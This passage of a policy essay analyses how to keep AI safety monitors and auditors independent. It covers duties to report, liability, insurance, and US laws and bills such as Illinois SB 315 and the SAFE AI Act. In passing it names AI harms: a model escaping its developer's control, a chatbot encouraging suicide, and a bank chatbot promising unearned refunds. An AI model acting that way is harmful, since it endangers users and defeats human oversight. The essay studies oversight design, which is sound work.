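If a monitor can publish its findings or alert a regulator, a client gains less by staying silent about them. This remedy suits cases like Tumbler Ridge, where the first check worked but the client decided not to act. Its main drawback is that people whom the monitor reports by mistake lose privacy.

A legal duty to report might protect the vendor better than a right to do so. A vendor that chooses to report a client could lose that client to a competitor that reports less. If every vendor has to report the same facts, the client gains little by switching, and d falls.

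Anthropic has proposed such a duty for a narrow set of dangers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the company's draft would require evaluators to register with the Commerce Department and would let developers pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator would have to report any imminent risk listed in the bill to the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. The listed risks involve biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model that escapes its developer's control, so the duty would not cover a chatbot that encouraged one user's suicide. The draft would also override some state AI laws, which could benefit Anthropic.

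A monitor may also need legal protection from its client. Brundage and colleagues worry that a company could sue an auditor over an honest report that hurt the company's share price. They propose a safe harbor that would legally protect people who test in good faith under disclosed rules and handle sensitive information responsibly, but would not excuse negligence. Even then, a client that fears what a monitor may say can give it less information. A monitor could also misuse its right to publish by threatening to release findings unless the client renewed its contract.

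### Liability and insurance

Making vendors pay for negligent misses raises L, and a lawsuit may also raise q because it can force a company to hand over records. But a small vendor can't lose more than it is worth, so a huge judgment may add little deterrence. Brundage and colleagues also warn that auditors may refuse to examine the riskiest systems if a mistake could ruin them.

Liability can also increase false alarms. In the formula for school monitoring, doubling what a missed danger costs the vendor roughly halves how likely a danger must be before the vendor sends an alert. Even a careful monitor misses some violations, so a court would have to separate carelessness from bad luck. It could ask whether the vendor tested its recall, fixed known faults and told the client about them. Otherwise, a vendor might avoid measuring its misses so that nobody could show it knew about them.

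A developer that must pay for the harm its model does has more reason to want early warnings, so developer liability may lower d even if the developer still picks the monitor. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

An insurer that covers those losses would want an accurate monitor for the same reason. If the insurer hired the monitor, a vendor that hid faults could lose the contract, and d could become negative. But the insurer cares only about losses it must pay. If a policy pays at most $10 million and an accident does $200 million of harm, the insurer bears 5 percent of it. Insurers that compete for customers might also accept weak monitoring, as New York's garages became more lenient when rivals were nearby.

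Brundage and colleagues think insurance is most plausible for the everyday risks of using AI. A bank's chatbot that wrongly promises refunds should produce enough claims for an insurer to learn from, but there is no claims record for a catastrophe caused by a new model. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments decide quickly on insurers' requests for these exclusions and require developers that sell to the state to carry explicit AI coverage.

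A vendor's own insurance could weaken the remedy. If the policy pays out when the vendor misses something, the vendor's L shrinks unless the insurer then raises the premium or refuses to renew.

### What the laws require

In the United States, only Illinois requires independent audits of large AI developers. Advocates wanted the same requirement in California and New York, but neither state kept it in its final law, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

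| Law or proposal | Outside check | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audit | Signed; audits begin in 2028 |
| California SB 53 | No audit required | Signed |
| New York RAISE Act | No audit required | Signed |
| White House accord | One external auditor per company | Voluntary |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Discussion draft in Congress |
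| MONITOR Act and FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | Bills in Congress |

The Illinois law applies to developers that train very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). A first violation can cost up to $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered, and each later violation can cost up to $3 million.

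In the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* from before the governor signed it, the developer selects and pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the results, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor gets all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, although the developer can require it to read them on site and restrict its notes. The lead auditor must sign the report, which must list conflicts of interest.

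These rules stop a developer from paying more for a clean report, but not from hiring a different auditor the year after a bad one. Brundage and colleagues make the same objection to relying on a ban on payment by results. The text creates neither a body to inspect auditors nor a fine for auditors that file false reports, so it does little to raise q or L for the auditor. The published report may help, because outsiders can compare it with later events.

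The audit checks whether the developer follows the law's rules on managing catastrophic risk, which means harm such as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people in one incident. The Tumbler Ridge shooting, in which eight people died, would probably fall outside this definition. The audit doesn't specifically cover live monitoring. If a developer's safety plan includes a live monitor, the auditor may have to check that the developer uses it as promised, but the law sets no minimum recall. A vendor that filters a bank's chatbot isn't a developer of a large model, so the audit duty doesn't apply to it.

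The act's whistleblower protection has a similar gap. It covers employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, but doesn't explicitly include a contractor's staff, so a TaskUs reviewer might not be protected. California lets covered employees sue over retaliation, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

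California's law relies on developers to design and disclose their own safety practices, and gives the state some power to verify what they say. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this as a way to gather evidence while the technology changes quickly. It also says California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. One of the report's writers has since moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI. Such moves are common in a small field, and they are why Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit.

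SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026. The agreement is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Because each company hires its own auditor, the agreement does not reduce d. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups had told the Senate in September that voluntary commitments cover only what companies allow, and had asked for mandatory, independent audits.

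The SAFE AI Act would go furthest, because its evaluators would work for the government and would not need a developer to renew their contract. They would test models before developers released them or used them internally. But a government can have its own reasons to ignore a fault, such as wanting to use the model itself or beat a foreign rival. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

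### The case against mandatory audits

The shortage of qualified people is probably the best practical argument against mandating audits quickly. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that evaluation nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time employees working on the safety of frontier AI. Apollo Research had about 15 to 20 staff, and METR had 21 to 50. If a law required many audits at once, firms that don't understand the systems could end up doing them. Illinois's delay until 2028 gives the field time to train people, and Brundage and colleagues suggest recruiting university researchers.

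Scarcity also has one advantage, because an auditor with a waiting list can soon replace the income from a lost client. A mandate would increase demand and might make established auditors more independent, at least until new competitors arrived.

Mandatory audits can also become a formality. A developer might write a vague safety plan that it can easily follow, and an auditor who checks only compliance with the plan would have to approve it. Detailed standards would make this harder, but they could go out of date within months. Brundage and colleagues propose fixed goals with flexible methods. This would leave more to the auditor's judgment, so the auditor's independence would matter more.

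Accreditation would burden small firms most. If the paperwork occupied two people full time, it would take up a tenth of White Circle's 20 staff but only 0.2 percent of a vendor with 1,000. Small vendors might leave the market or sell themselves to larger ones. Large vendors have an additional reason to be honest because they have more clients to lose, but if only a few vendors remained, clients would find it difficult to rotate between them, and many clients could miss the same problems. Illinois avoids part of this problem by exempting smaller developers, but the exemption can't prevent a few large audit firms from winning most of the work.

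Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments start with their own purchases. A health department could refuse to buy an AI system that hasn't been audited, and could choose and pay the auditor itself. This would leave out developers that don't sell to the state, but it would cover vendors that the Illinois law does not. A public agency could require its chatbot's filter to pass a test with planted cases every few months, and publish the results.
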